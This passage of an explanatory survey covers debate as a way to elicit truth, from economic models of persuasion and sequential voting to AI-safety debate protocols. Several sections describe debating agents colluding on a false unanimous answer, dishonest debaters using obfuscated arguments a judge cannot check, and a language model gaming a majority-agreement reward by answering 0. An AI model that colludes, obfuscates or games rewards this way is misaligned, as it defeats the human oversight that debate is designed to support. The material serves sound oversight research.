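In all of these equilibria the agents answer unanimously, so the debate phase never begins and the human sees no evidence. The evidence affects the agents' answers only through the threat of a debate. Two agents tell the truth because each knows that a lie would lose if the other contradicted it. With three agents, the threat does not keep them honest, because the side with two agents would win the debate whether or not it was right.

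The human therefore learns nothing from how the debate went. Two agents who agree on the truth look the same to the human as three who agree on a falsehood, apart from their number. Chung and Duggan's spouses go through their arguments before they decide. Here the agents agree at the mere prospect of arguing, so nobody gives a reason that the human could check or reuse.

The rules also limit the human to answers that some agent has given. Even a human who knew that three ill-disposed agents always lie could not reject their unanimous answer and choose the other one, which must be true since there are only two possible answers. Dropping this restriction would change the game, because agents who expected the human to reverse their answer would no longer gain by agreeing on it.

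### What happens under other rules

The result for even numbers depends on agents sharing the reward. With two agents, λ > 0 and ε < 0, competition for the shared reward keeps both honest. If every agent who gave the chosen answer instead receives the full payoff of 1, the second agent gets 1 + ε for contradicting a lie and 1 for joining it. Since ε < 0, it joins, so the first agent can safely lie, and both do. Without sharing, agents have no reason to prefer a smaller winning side, so the sign of ε decides the outcome for any number of agents.

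If two agents instead commit to their answers at the same time and λ is positive, telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Its payoff is 1/2 + ε, compared with ε for lying, if the other agent tells the truth, and 1 + ε, compared with 1/2, if the other agent lies. This is a firmer result than the sequential game gives. With three or more agents, however, universal truth-telling and universal lying are both Nash equilibria, because an agent who deviates alone loses, and the theory does not predict which will occur. Having the agents speak in order selects one of the two, and for three agents with negative ε it selects universal lying.

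The assumption that the human neglects selection is realistic for many people but not all. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with this guess, but not all of those that contradicted it. The participants knew how the computer chose, and a control group received equivalent information with nothing missing. Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Among those with a clear and stable way of answering, 87% either ignored the missing numbers entirely or corrected for them exactly. A short reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half.

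A human who did allow for selection would not necessarily get better answers, because they would also need to tell good evidence from bad. Sornwanee's agents can always find evidence for whatever they have claimed, so having evidence does not make an agent more likely to be right. A human who realised this but could not judge the evidence's strength would disregard it and choose whichever answer they thought likelier at the start. That answer would need only one backer to win, so two or more agents with a small ε would all name it, true or not, and the human would end up with their own first opinion. If the human could measure strength accurately and knew the sign of λ, one round would reveal the truth, because the true answer would need only one backer and all the agents would give it.

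### More than two answers

The theorems cover only questions with two possible answers. With any number of false answers, two agents with λ > 0 still tell the truth, because the second agent can always beat a false answer and keep the whole reward. With three slightly ill-disposed agents and three possible answers, the agents again all give the same false answer, but the theory no longer determines which one.

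A debate among four agents is less reliable. Suppose λ is positive, ε is slightly negative, and the possible answers are the truth, a falsehood F and another falsehood G that the human finds less plausible than F. All four telling the truth is still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the agents answer F, G, F and F, and the human adopts F without hearing the truth from anyone. The first agent prefers this outcome because it shares the reward with two others instead of three.

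The second agent accepts this because it cannot win. If it joined F, the last two agents would name the truth, which would win the two-against-two debate. If it named the truth, the third agent would name G and the fourth would join G. The fourth agent would then gain just as much by joining F, so the equilibrium depends on how that agent breaks the tie. It is still a subgame perfect equilibrium, so an even number of agents no longer guarantees the truth.

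Research on sequential voting has found a similar difference between two alternatives and three. Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting*, study voters who know one another's preferences, vote publicly in turn and care only about who wins. The majority's favourite always wins when there are two alternatives but can lose when there are three. In a two-voter example that they take from earlier work, the first voter ranks the alternatives A, C, B and the second ranks them B, A, C. C wins any tie it is in, and B wins a tie with A. If the first voter votes for A, the second votes for B, and B wins. The first voter likes B least and so votes for C, which then wins whatever the second voter does, even though both voters prefer A to C.

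*Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) proves that when five or more people vote strategically in sequence, the winner under many common voting rules can be one of the bottom two choices of almost every voter. In the paper's simulations, however, more voters on average preferred the winner under strategic sequential voting to the winner under truthful voting than the reverse.

### Voters who want to back the winner

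Sornwanee's agents resemble voters who enjoy having voted for the winner. In *Sequential Voting with Externalities*, Alon, Babaioff and colleagues (2012) model people who "like" or "dislike" posts on a social network, and committee members who don't want to have voted against a future colleague. Each voter prefers one of two alternatives and votes after seeing the earlier votes. A voter gets α for voting for their favourite when it wins, a smaller payoff γ for voting for the other alternative when it wins, and a still smaller payoff β for voting for their favourite when it loses.

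Let *p* be the probability that a voter prefers the more popular alternative. For any odd number of voters, all of them following the first voter is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if

γ ≥ *p*α + (1 − *p*)β.

If the inequality is strict, this is the only such equilibrium. Suppose that α is 10, γ is 6, β is 1 and preferences are evenly divided. The second voter dislikes the first voter's choice. Joining it yields 6. Opposing it creates a tie that the third voter will break, which yields 10 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 5.5. So the second voter joins, and everyone after that does the same.

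The condition does not depend on the number of voters, so a larger electorate does not prevent herding. It only makes the herd's choice less likely to match what most voters want. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either side, the first of three voters shares the majority's preference 75% of the time, but the first of 101 does so only about 54%. Alon and colleagues also consider a vote that continues until one side leads by some large margin. Raising this margin doesn't prevent herding either, because herding starts at a small lead that depends only on α, β and γ.

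Voters in Alon and colleagues' model herd for a different reason than agents in Sornwanee's. The first voter votes sincerely, and the others follow because they do not know what later voters will prefer. Sornwanee's first agent knows how the others will respond, and that expected response determines its answer, so speaking first gives it no further influence over the result. Parity also does not matter in the voting model, where the reward for backing the winner does not shrink as more people join.

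Unlike the voters in the previous two models, those in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (Callander, 2007) have a reason to seek the truth. They want the better candidate to win but are unsure which one is better, and they also want to have voted for the winner. In one equilibrium, a bandwagon is certain to start eventually, but not always after the first vote or two, so the result reflects some real information. Callander finds that sequential voting works better when one candidate is well ahead, and simultaneous voting works better when the race is close.

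In *Majority rule when voters like to win* (2008), Callander finds that the wish to back the winner also creates several equilibria when people vote simultaneously, much as it does for three of Sornwanee's agents who commit at once. In some of these equilibria, the voters' information leads them to elect the worse candidate. Callander's voters make mistakes partly out of ignorance, but Sornwanee's agents all know the truth, so giving them more knowledge would not make them more honest.

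Laboratory experiments suggest that the way people are paid changes how readily they follow others. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, gave each participant a private clue about which of two states was real and had participants announce their guesses in turn. When participants were paid for being right individually, cascades appeared, in which people followed earlier announcements instead of their own clues. Paying everyone according to whether the majority was right sharply reduced the cascades. Cascades were substantial when matching the majority paid more than being right. The human in Sornwanee's model cannot pay players for a correct majority, the scheme that worked best, because doing so requires knowing the right answer.

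In *Coordinated voting in sequential and simultaneous elections*, Dasgupta, Randazzo and colleagues (2008) also paid voters most for voting with the majority. Voting in turn helped them settle on one alternative when they knew little about one another's preferences, but the order of voting made no difference when they knew more. This is a mild reason to doubt Sornwanee's theory, in which the agents know everything about one another and the order of play still determines the outcome.

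AI training provides a cruder example of a reward for agreement leading to false answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems by rewarding each answer that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. The model learned to answer 0 to unrelated problems, even when its working had reached the right result. As in Sornwanee's equilibrium, the reward depended on agreement, so a false answer earned the full reward if every attempt gave it. Unlike the players in that equilibrium, the model had no opponents to predict and took no turns.

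## The case that rivalry brings out the truth under good rules

Unlike Sornwanee, many economists who study persuasion assume that the facts limit what each side can show. If evidence is verifiable, the side with the weaker case has less of it, and the other side has a motive to produce whatever the weaker side leaves out. How far this helps a judge depends on what the players want, how much the judge has time to hear and how the judge decides.

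### What one side hides, the other discloses

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition. Suppose a seller has a verifiable inspection report that rates a used car from 1 to 10. A seller whose car rates 10 will show the report. Buyers can then infer that a missing report means 9 at most, so a seller whose car rates 9 will show it too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until a missing report means a rating of 1, so buyers can learn the rating of any car from a single self-interested seller.

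This works only if the buyer knows that the report exists and that the seller wants a high price. A naive buyer who treats a missing report as no news will overpay for a bad car. Competition does not generally protect such a buyer, because two people who both profit from the sale will both hide a bad report, but Milgrom and Roberts found that it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a rival dealer has a copy of the report and wants the price to be low. If the buyer would guess 5 without the report, the seller will show it when the true rating is 7 and the dealer will show it when the true rating is 3, so in both cases the buyer only has to read it.

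The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition that, whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. That party must also be able to prove it, which the second expert in the workshop case could not do because the papers had burned. The judge also needs time to examine what the parties produce, and many judges do not have that time.

### A judge with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a judge who is short of time. In one example, two friends disagree about which of two television channels is better, and each tries to persuade a listener. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel for that day. Both friends know all five reports, and the listener knows none. The listener wants to choose the channel that is better on at least three days. Each report is equally likely to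 favour either channel, independently of the others, so all 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of reports are equally likely. Each friend can cite only reports that favour their own channel.

A friend can cite three favorable reports only if their channel deserves to win, so a listener who could hear three reports from one friend would never go wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two reports in total and, for each of three formats, look for the rule that misjudges the fewest states.

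| Format | Fewest states misjudged, out of 32 | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One friend cites two reports | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both friends cite one report at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| One friend cites a report, then the other answers with one | 3 | 9.4% |

Of the two friends, Anna argues for channel A and Ben for channel B. If only Anna speaks and any two reports favouring A are enough for her to win, she wins wrongly in all ten states in which exactly two days favour A. The listener does better if he requires both reports to come from the same part of the week, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday to Friday. If three days favour A, at least two of them fall in the same part, so Anna never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly in only four states.

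When Anna and Ben speak at the same time, neither knows which day the other will cite. One of the best rules treats the week as a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and lets Ben win only if the day he cites is next to the one Anna cites. Suppose that only Monday and Tuesday favour channel A. Ben should win, but he has to cite Friday if Anna cites Monday, and Wednesday if she cites Tuesday. He can only guess, so he wins half the time. Under this rule, the outcome is an even gamble in ten states, which amounts to five mistakes.

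If Ben speaks second, he knows what he has to answer. One rule that achieves the minimum of three mistakes is:

| Anna cites | Ben wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Anna wins whenever she can cite a day for which Ben has no winning answer. She wins when she should lose if only Monday and Tuesday favour her channel, or only Wednesday and Thursday. She loses when she should win if Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour it, because Ben can then answer any day she cites with Tuesday or Thursday. In all three cases the days split three to two, so the listener's channel is only slightly worse than the other.

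### Why the answer depends on the argument

Under this rule, Tuesday defeats Monday but Wednesday does not, although a report on Tuesday is no more informative than one on Wednesday. The listener also learns from which day Ben chooses to cite. If he answers Monday with Wednesday, the listener learns that Wednesday favours channel B and infers that Tuesday favours channel A, since Ben would otherwise have cited Tuesday and won. Channel A then has two days and channel B one, with two unknown, so channel A is better with probability 3/4.

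If Ben answers with Tuesday, the listener can infer that Anna had no unanswerable day, because she would have opened with it. Five states are consistent with this exchange, and channel A is better in only one of them. In both cases the listener learns about more than two days from two reports.

The rule is also odd in that neither Monday nor Wednesday defeats the other, so whichever of the two Anna cites first stands. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this, in which neither argument is stronger.

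People do seem to judge a counterargument in relation to the argument it answers. Of 58 students at Tel Aviv University, about 69% thought Wednesday was a better reply to Tuesday than Thursday. Another 62 students imagined debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. When the opponent cited a decline in Amsterdam, 78% chose to reply with an improvement in Brussels rather than in Mexico City, Manila or Cairo. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a listener takes a distant reply as an admission that the speaker had no closer one.

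These surveys do not show that people use anything like the best rule, which is hard to remember and has no natural description. Simpler rules do worse. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a rule that makes the second speaker answer with a neighbouring item on a line, such as an adjacent weekday, gives the wrong verdict in five states. A rule that makes the second speaker answer from the same part of the week gives the wrong verdict in seven, while the one-speaker rule based on the same division does so in four. So in this model hearing a rival helps only slightly, and it doesn't help at all if the rule has to be simple.

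Rivalry helps much more if the speakers may also make claims without proving them. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which Anna names three days that she says favour her channel, and Ben wins if and only if he can produce a report showing that one of them does not. Anna can bluff, but she always loses if she does, so the listener makes no mistakes and reads at most one report. Similarly, in AI debate protocols, one side makes a large claim and the other finds the part to check. The method fails if Ben does not know the reports or prefers to let Anna win.

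### Whether the judge must be bound by the rule

Glazer and Rubinstein first assume that the listener commits to a rule before the debate. This commitment could matter a great deal, because a rule that works well on average might require the listener to choose the channel that looks worse after a particular exchange. If the friends expected the listener to break the rule in that case, they would argue differently.

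The three-mistake rule does not have this problem. After each exchange that can occur in equilibrium, it picks the channel that is more likely to be better given how the friends play, so a listener who is free to ignore the rule has no reason to. But without an announced rule, the three may settle into a worse equilibrium. In one, Anna cites the first day that favours her channel, and Ben cites the next day that favours his. The listener assumes that any skipped days favour the other side, counts the days known to favour each channel, and gives ties to Anna. The listener draws correct inferences here too, but misjudges seven states.

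### Rewarding the side with more evidence

Heckett and Conitzer rely on a public commitment of this kind. In the numerical version of their example, the politician knows of 40 increases in the minimum wage. Productivity moved in one direction after 32 of them and in the other after 8, and the politician wants to know which direction was more common. Both economists can supply the four cases required, so the politician learns nothing by counting the submissions.

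The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets of four, while the economist with 8 can form only 70. The politician can exploit this difference by adding a requirement unrelated to wages, such as a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more cases is more likely to be able to meet it.

A more systematic method is to randomly rank every set of four that either economist might submit, before they submit anything, and to announce that the higher-ranked submission will win. Each economist then does best to submit their highest-ranked available set, whatever the other does. Together they have 36,030 available sets, each equally likely to rank highest. The wrong side has 70 of these, so it wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

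In general, let *W* be the number of submissions available to the side that should win and *L* the number available to the other side. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule has an error of at most

E[*L* / (*W* + *L*)],

where E denotes the average over the possible scenarios. The bound holds even if neither side knows what evidence the other has.

By the same formula, if the politician asked for one case instead of four, the error would be 8/40, or 20%. With two cases it would be about 5%, and with three about 1%. If the politician could check nine cases from each side, there would be no error, because the weaker side has only eight. Asking for more evidence therefore helps a great deal when one side has much less of it, but it helps less when the sides are nearly even. If the 40 cases split 21 to 19, asking for four still leaves an error of 39%.

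### What the debaters know about each other

A judge can do better still if each side knows what evidence the other has. For this case, Heckett and Conitzer highlight a small random selection of the possible submissions, and a highlighted submission beats any that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted submissions, a coin toss decides in advance which side would win. At the highlighting probability they choose, the economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted submissions available on average, and the economist with 8 cases has about 0.3. Even if the weaker side has one, the stronger side only needs to find one of its own that won the toss against it. The error is at most 0.0035%.

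For the general result, let *m* be the smallest number of submissions that the deserving side ever has, *n* the largest number that the other side ever has, and *r* = *m*/*n*. If *r* is at least 4, some rule has an error of at most

e^(−√*r*/2) + (e/2)^(−*r*/2) + (1/e) · *r*^(−log₄(log₄(*r*)/e)).

As *r* grows, this falls faster than 1/*r*, 1/*r*² or any other fixed power, but the advantage appears slowly. In the economists' case, *r* is about 514 and the formula still gives about 4%. The figure of 0.0035% comes from a more detailed version of the theorem, with its parameters tuned to the example.

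No such improvement is possible in general when the sides don't know each other's evidence. Heckett and Conitzer construct debates of this kind in which every rule has an error of at least *n*/(2*m*). They also show that giving the deserving side more evidence can increase the error. Suppose the possible submissions are rock, paper and scissors. Each side has exactly one, and the deserving side always has the one that beats its opponent's. The usual rules of the game then pick the right winner every time. If the deserving side instead has all three, it can no longer tell what its opponent has, and every rule has an error of at least 1/6.

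### Finding a perfect rule

Random rules are useful partly because the best rule can be hard to find. Heckett and Conitzer show that one can calculate a given rule's error in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But deciding whether any rule has zero error is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No one knows whether such methods exist; this is the P versus NP problem.

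The proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is to assign truth values to variables so that all of a set of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false" are satisfied. The first debater should win in some scenarios, by choosing "true" or "false" for a variable, and the second should win in the rest, by naming a variable that makes a clause true. A rule without errors must contain an assignment that satisfies every clause, so finding out whether such a rule exists solves the puzzle.

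This result concerns perfect rules for arbitrary debates, but the politician does not need a perfect rule. If the deserving side has far more evidence, a ranking drawn at random will usually be good enough.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the side with more evidence is right. This is true by definition for the politician, because the question is which outcome was more common in the past. Suppose the question were instead whether a higher minimum wage would raise productivity next year. The 32 cases might come from economies unlike the politician's own and point to the wrong answer, which the rule would then favour 99.8% of the time. The result also depends on how cases are counted, as it does in Chung and Duggan's debate. If the economist with 8 cases can split each into two regional ones, the number of available sets rises from 70 to 1,820 and the error from 0.2% to 4.8%.

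The bounds also assume that the judge can enforce any rule that assigns a winner to each pair of strategies. In a debate of several rounds, a strategy includes replies to statements that the opponent never makes, and the judge doesn't see those replies. The judge therefore cannot reward one strategy and punish another that differs only in those unseen replies. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether similar bounds hold under this restriction.

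### When a longer debate cannot help

For the two economists, a longer exchange exposes the weaker side because that side runs out of genuine cases, but the outcome is different if it can make things up. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who must choose between an expert and a quack. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the number and the quack knows nothing about it, but both know which of them is the expert. The judge has only a rough estimate, which may be off by up to *d* in either direction. Each speaker names a number and wants to be chosen. The paper's main application is a human rater comparing two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant sources.

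In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. If only one number lies within *d* of the judge's estimate, the judge picks that speaker and is always right. If both do, the judge has no way to tell them apart and is right half the time. The overall probability of picking the quack is

½(*d* − *d*²/3),

which is 13.5% when *d* is 0.3.

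When both speakers' numbers fit the estimate, the judge favours the more extreme one. A number at either end of the range is only half as likely to fit as one in the middle (when *d* is at most 0.5), so if the judge broke ties with a fair coin, the quack would stick to moderate numbers. In one version of the rule with *d* = 0.3, a speaker who names 1 or −1 wins 90% of these ties. Favouring extreme numbers in a tie doesn't make the judge less accurate, because the two speakers are equally credible at that point. The expert still has no reason to lie, since a false number is less likely to fit.

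Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other form of communication gives the judge a better equilibrium. Once the expert is truthful, the judge is right exactly when the quack loses. This makes the game between the judge and the quack zero-sum, so the judge gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. Further rounds do not help because the quack can invent a number and then answer every question as an expert who had seen that number would. If the invented number fits the judge's estimate, the quack and the expert are equally believable, however long the questioning lasts.

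When *d* is below 1/4 and the speakers report in turn, with the second hearing the first, every equilibrium with a truthful expert is worse for the judge than simultaneous reports. Glazer and Rubinstein rank the two formats the other way around. The results probably differ because Ben cannot invent a report on Tuesday, however much he learns from Anna, whereas a quack who speaks second can name a number close to the expert's.

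The conclusion that debate cannot help rests on several assumptions. One is that the quack knows no more than a garbled version of what the expert knows. If each has separate information about the truth, the proof that the expert will be honest no longer applies. Another is that the judge must pick one of the two. A judge who could credibly threaten to pick neither could identify the expert for certain, since both speakers know who it is. For example, the judge could ask both who the expert is and pick neither if they disagree, so the quack would gain nothing by lying. Hörner and Onuchic also suggest that a structured debate might help if the speakers' levels of expertise were not tied together, because informed speakers might know which questions would expose an ignorant one.

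### Rivals who want to influence a decision

The speakers in these models want only to win, but an AI company may care more about what a user goes on to do. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who consults several AI models before choosing an action. Each provider has its own interests and commits to a rule for how its model responds to anything the user might say. The user knows these rules and makes the best use of them.

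The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s payoff. There must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

Such weighted averages form the convex hull of the providers' payoffs, so the condition requires the user's payoff to lie in or near this hull, up to a constant. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours treatments that work, but also its sponsor's drug. If every treatment is a drug from one of these companies, and the models' biases are equally strong, the biases cancel in the average, although no single model is trustworthy.

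Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove three results about the user's payoff:

- If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium the user does at least as well as with such a model, less 2ε.
- If the user simply reports honest expectations and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best, the user still does nearly as well as with full information. This requires the user's and the models' information to be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less to someone who already has the other.
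- If the user tries out all the models and then deals only with the best one, the guarantee of the first result holds relative to a perfectly aligned model, even if that model could not teach the user the best action.

The proof of the first result starts from equilibrium, where no provider gains by switching to the conversation rule that would serve the user best. The weighted sum of the providers' gains from this switch therefore cannot be positive. The user's own gain differs from that sum by at most 2ε, so the user would gain at most 2ε from the switch. In other words, if the user were badly informed, at least one provider would profit from informing them. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's condition that someone must always want the truth known, but here the providers' interests need not be directly opposed.

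The second result fails if the two sides' information is useful only in combination. Suppose the user and a model each hold one random binary digit, and the right action depends on whether the digits match. Each side honestly puts the chance of a match at 50%, and hearing the other's estimate doesn't change that, so they agree at once and learn nothing. With the right kind of information, longer conversations improve the guarantee, because the two sides' expectations converge on what they would believe if they pooled everything they knew.

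Collina and colleagues also tested whether the convex hull condition is realistic. They used the average human rating of each film in a database as the user's payoff and had a language model rate the films under 100 variations of a prompt. The best weighted average of these ratings had about 71% less squared error than the best single set, while a simple average had more error than that set. The result shows that a mixture can be much closer to a person's preferences than any of its parts. It is weaker evidence about competing companies, whose biases may have more in common than the errors of differently worded prompts.

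The doctor's case shows why shared biases matter. Suppose the options are physiotherapy and drugs from *k* companies, each of which values the sale of its own drug at *b* on top of the patient's benefit. With equal weights, the average of their payoffs favours every drug over physiotherapy by *b*/*k*. The best constant halves this, so the error ε is *b*/(2*k*), which shrinks as more companies enter the market. But if every company values the sale of any drug at *b*, ε is *b*/2 however many companies there are, and the doctor may never learn from any of their models that physiotherapy would work better.

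## The case for making honesty the winning strategy in AI debate

The doctor in the previous example cannot change the drug companies' biases. In AI debate, the developer who sets the rules also trains the debaters and decides what to reward. The aim is to find rules under which a model that cares only about winning does best by telling the truth.

### Two models rewarded for winning

Irving and colleagues propose a debate in which two copies of a model receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training adjusts the models to win more often. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

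"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact and never hears a full comparison of the two places. But each debater has a reason to raise the objection that is hardest to answer, so one exchange between strong debaters is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had. Similarly, an amateur can watch a single game of Go between two masters and make a good guess at which is stronger.

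Irving and colleagues hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They prove a narrower result about an idealised debate in which the judge is a computer program and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### How a debate can settle more than the judge can check

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total. Bob then picks the half where he thinks she is wrong, and she has to split that half the same way.

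| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | upper |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | upper |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | upper |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | lower |

Alice must now claim that 15 is prime, and she loses when the judge checks. Any false total would have forced her to give a false figure for at least one half at every stage, however she split it. If she had given the true total, six, and split it truthfully each time, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 100 rounds.

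The general theorem extends this idea to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge program that runs in polynomial time can solve some problems alone. If a debater may show it a proposed solution, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. If an opponent may reply, it can settle whether some statement withstands every reply. Each further turn lets it settle questions with one more layer of replies, and optimal debate can solve all of PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

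The proof is short. By a textbook theorem, every yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE is equivalent to a formula of the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

where *H* runs in polynomial time. Let *H* be the judge, let Alice choose the statements marked "there is" and let Bob choose those marked "for every". Alice can then force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

### What the proof assumes about honesty

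Honesty in this result is a strategy, such as giving the true count for every range, rather than an assumed trait of the debaters. The proof shows that a debater who plays this strategy beats any opponent. That real debaters will play it is an inference, based on the idea that a player who wants to win and is free to choose should choose the winning strategy. The rules force no one to defend a falsehood, since each debater chooses an answer and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues assign one player to lie in their experiment, but only as a test.

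The inference also requires at least three other conditions, one of which is that the honest debater is capable enough. Bob could pick the right half of the range only because he knew the true counts. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, which is one reason to make the debaters copies of the same model.

The judge also has to be good enough. In the experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then revealed three pixels each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. They chose their pixels using a search that could consult the judge, which brought them close to optimal play. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images. The figure fell to 74.4% when the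 liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. Debate made a weak judge much more accurate, but even when the liar had to commit, the best lie beat honest play on about 11% of the images, and a player who wanted to win would have lied on those.

Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium and stay there, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this. They describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a model that has started lying again. Play that is close to optimal may also be less honest than optimal play. A losing debater has reason to gamble, just as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight, and a misleading statement may be the best gamble available.

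### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A capable honest side turned out to be the hardest requirement to meet. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

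Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, then splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If they could always tell as the range narrowed, they could factor the number. This debate has the same form as the one about counting primes, except that Bob can no longer tell which half to pick.

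Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false but plausible assumptions to support almost anything.

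Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who picks steps at random has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. The honest debater can say only that each step is probably right but one of them is wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long and entirely correct argument, so the judge can't reject an argument on the basis of that complaint alone.

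Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope based on PSPACE had been too optimistic, since it relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. If the honest debater's resources are limited, the judge can trust roughly the conclusions that the debater could verify by going through a complete written argument. Human experts often have well-founded beliefs beyond those conclusions, because they may rely on concepts and experience that they cannot break into steps a layperson could check.

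### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to accept this limit and make the debate take as little work as possible within it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks such as drafting a long contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and no one has time to read every draft a model produces in training. In its basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

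If Alice's answer is right and she has reasoned correctly, any step Bob names will pass the check. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the reasoning himself. An honest player in either role needs little more computing time than the reasoning itself takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. Obfuscation fails because every step is written out and Bob can read them all.

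This guarantee assumes that the debaters can predict what the judge would say about any step. Judgements also vary between people, so a second protocol has Alice state probabilities. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, she might say that three-quarters of people would find a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find the study flawed is close to her figure. Under this protocol, the side with the right answer wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability.

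The number of raters is constant only in theory. It depends on *K*, which measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small errors in the judgements. With *K* equal to 1, the published protocol requires nearly 20 million judgements on the disputed step. The proof's constants are probably loose, but the protocol has to measure opinion to within 1/600, and an ordinary poll would need several hundred thousand answers to be that precise.

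The larger drawback is that Alice must write everything down. In the original proposal, the debaters could explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write out. In this version, a model that has written a complex program would also have to document why every part of it works.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to debates that explore only part of an argument, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

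Suppose Alice falsely claims that a product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither player knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and still give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks an interval and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten, by 0.1, and wrong one time in ten, by 0.9. On average she gains

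0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

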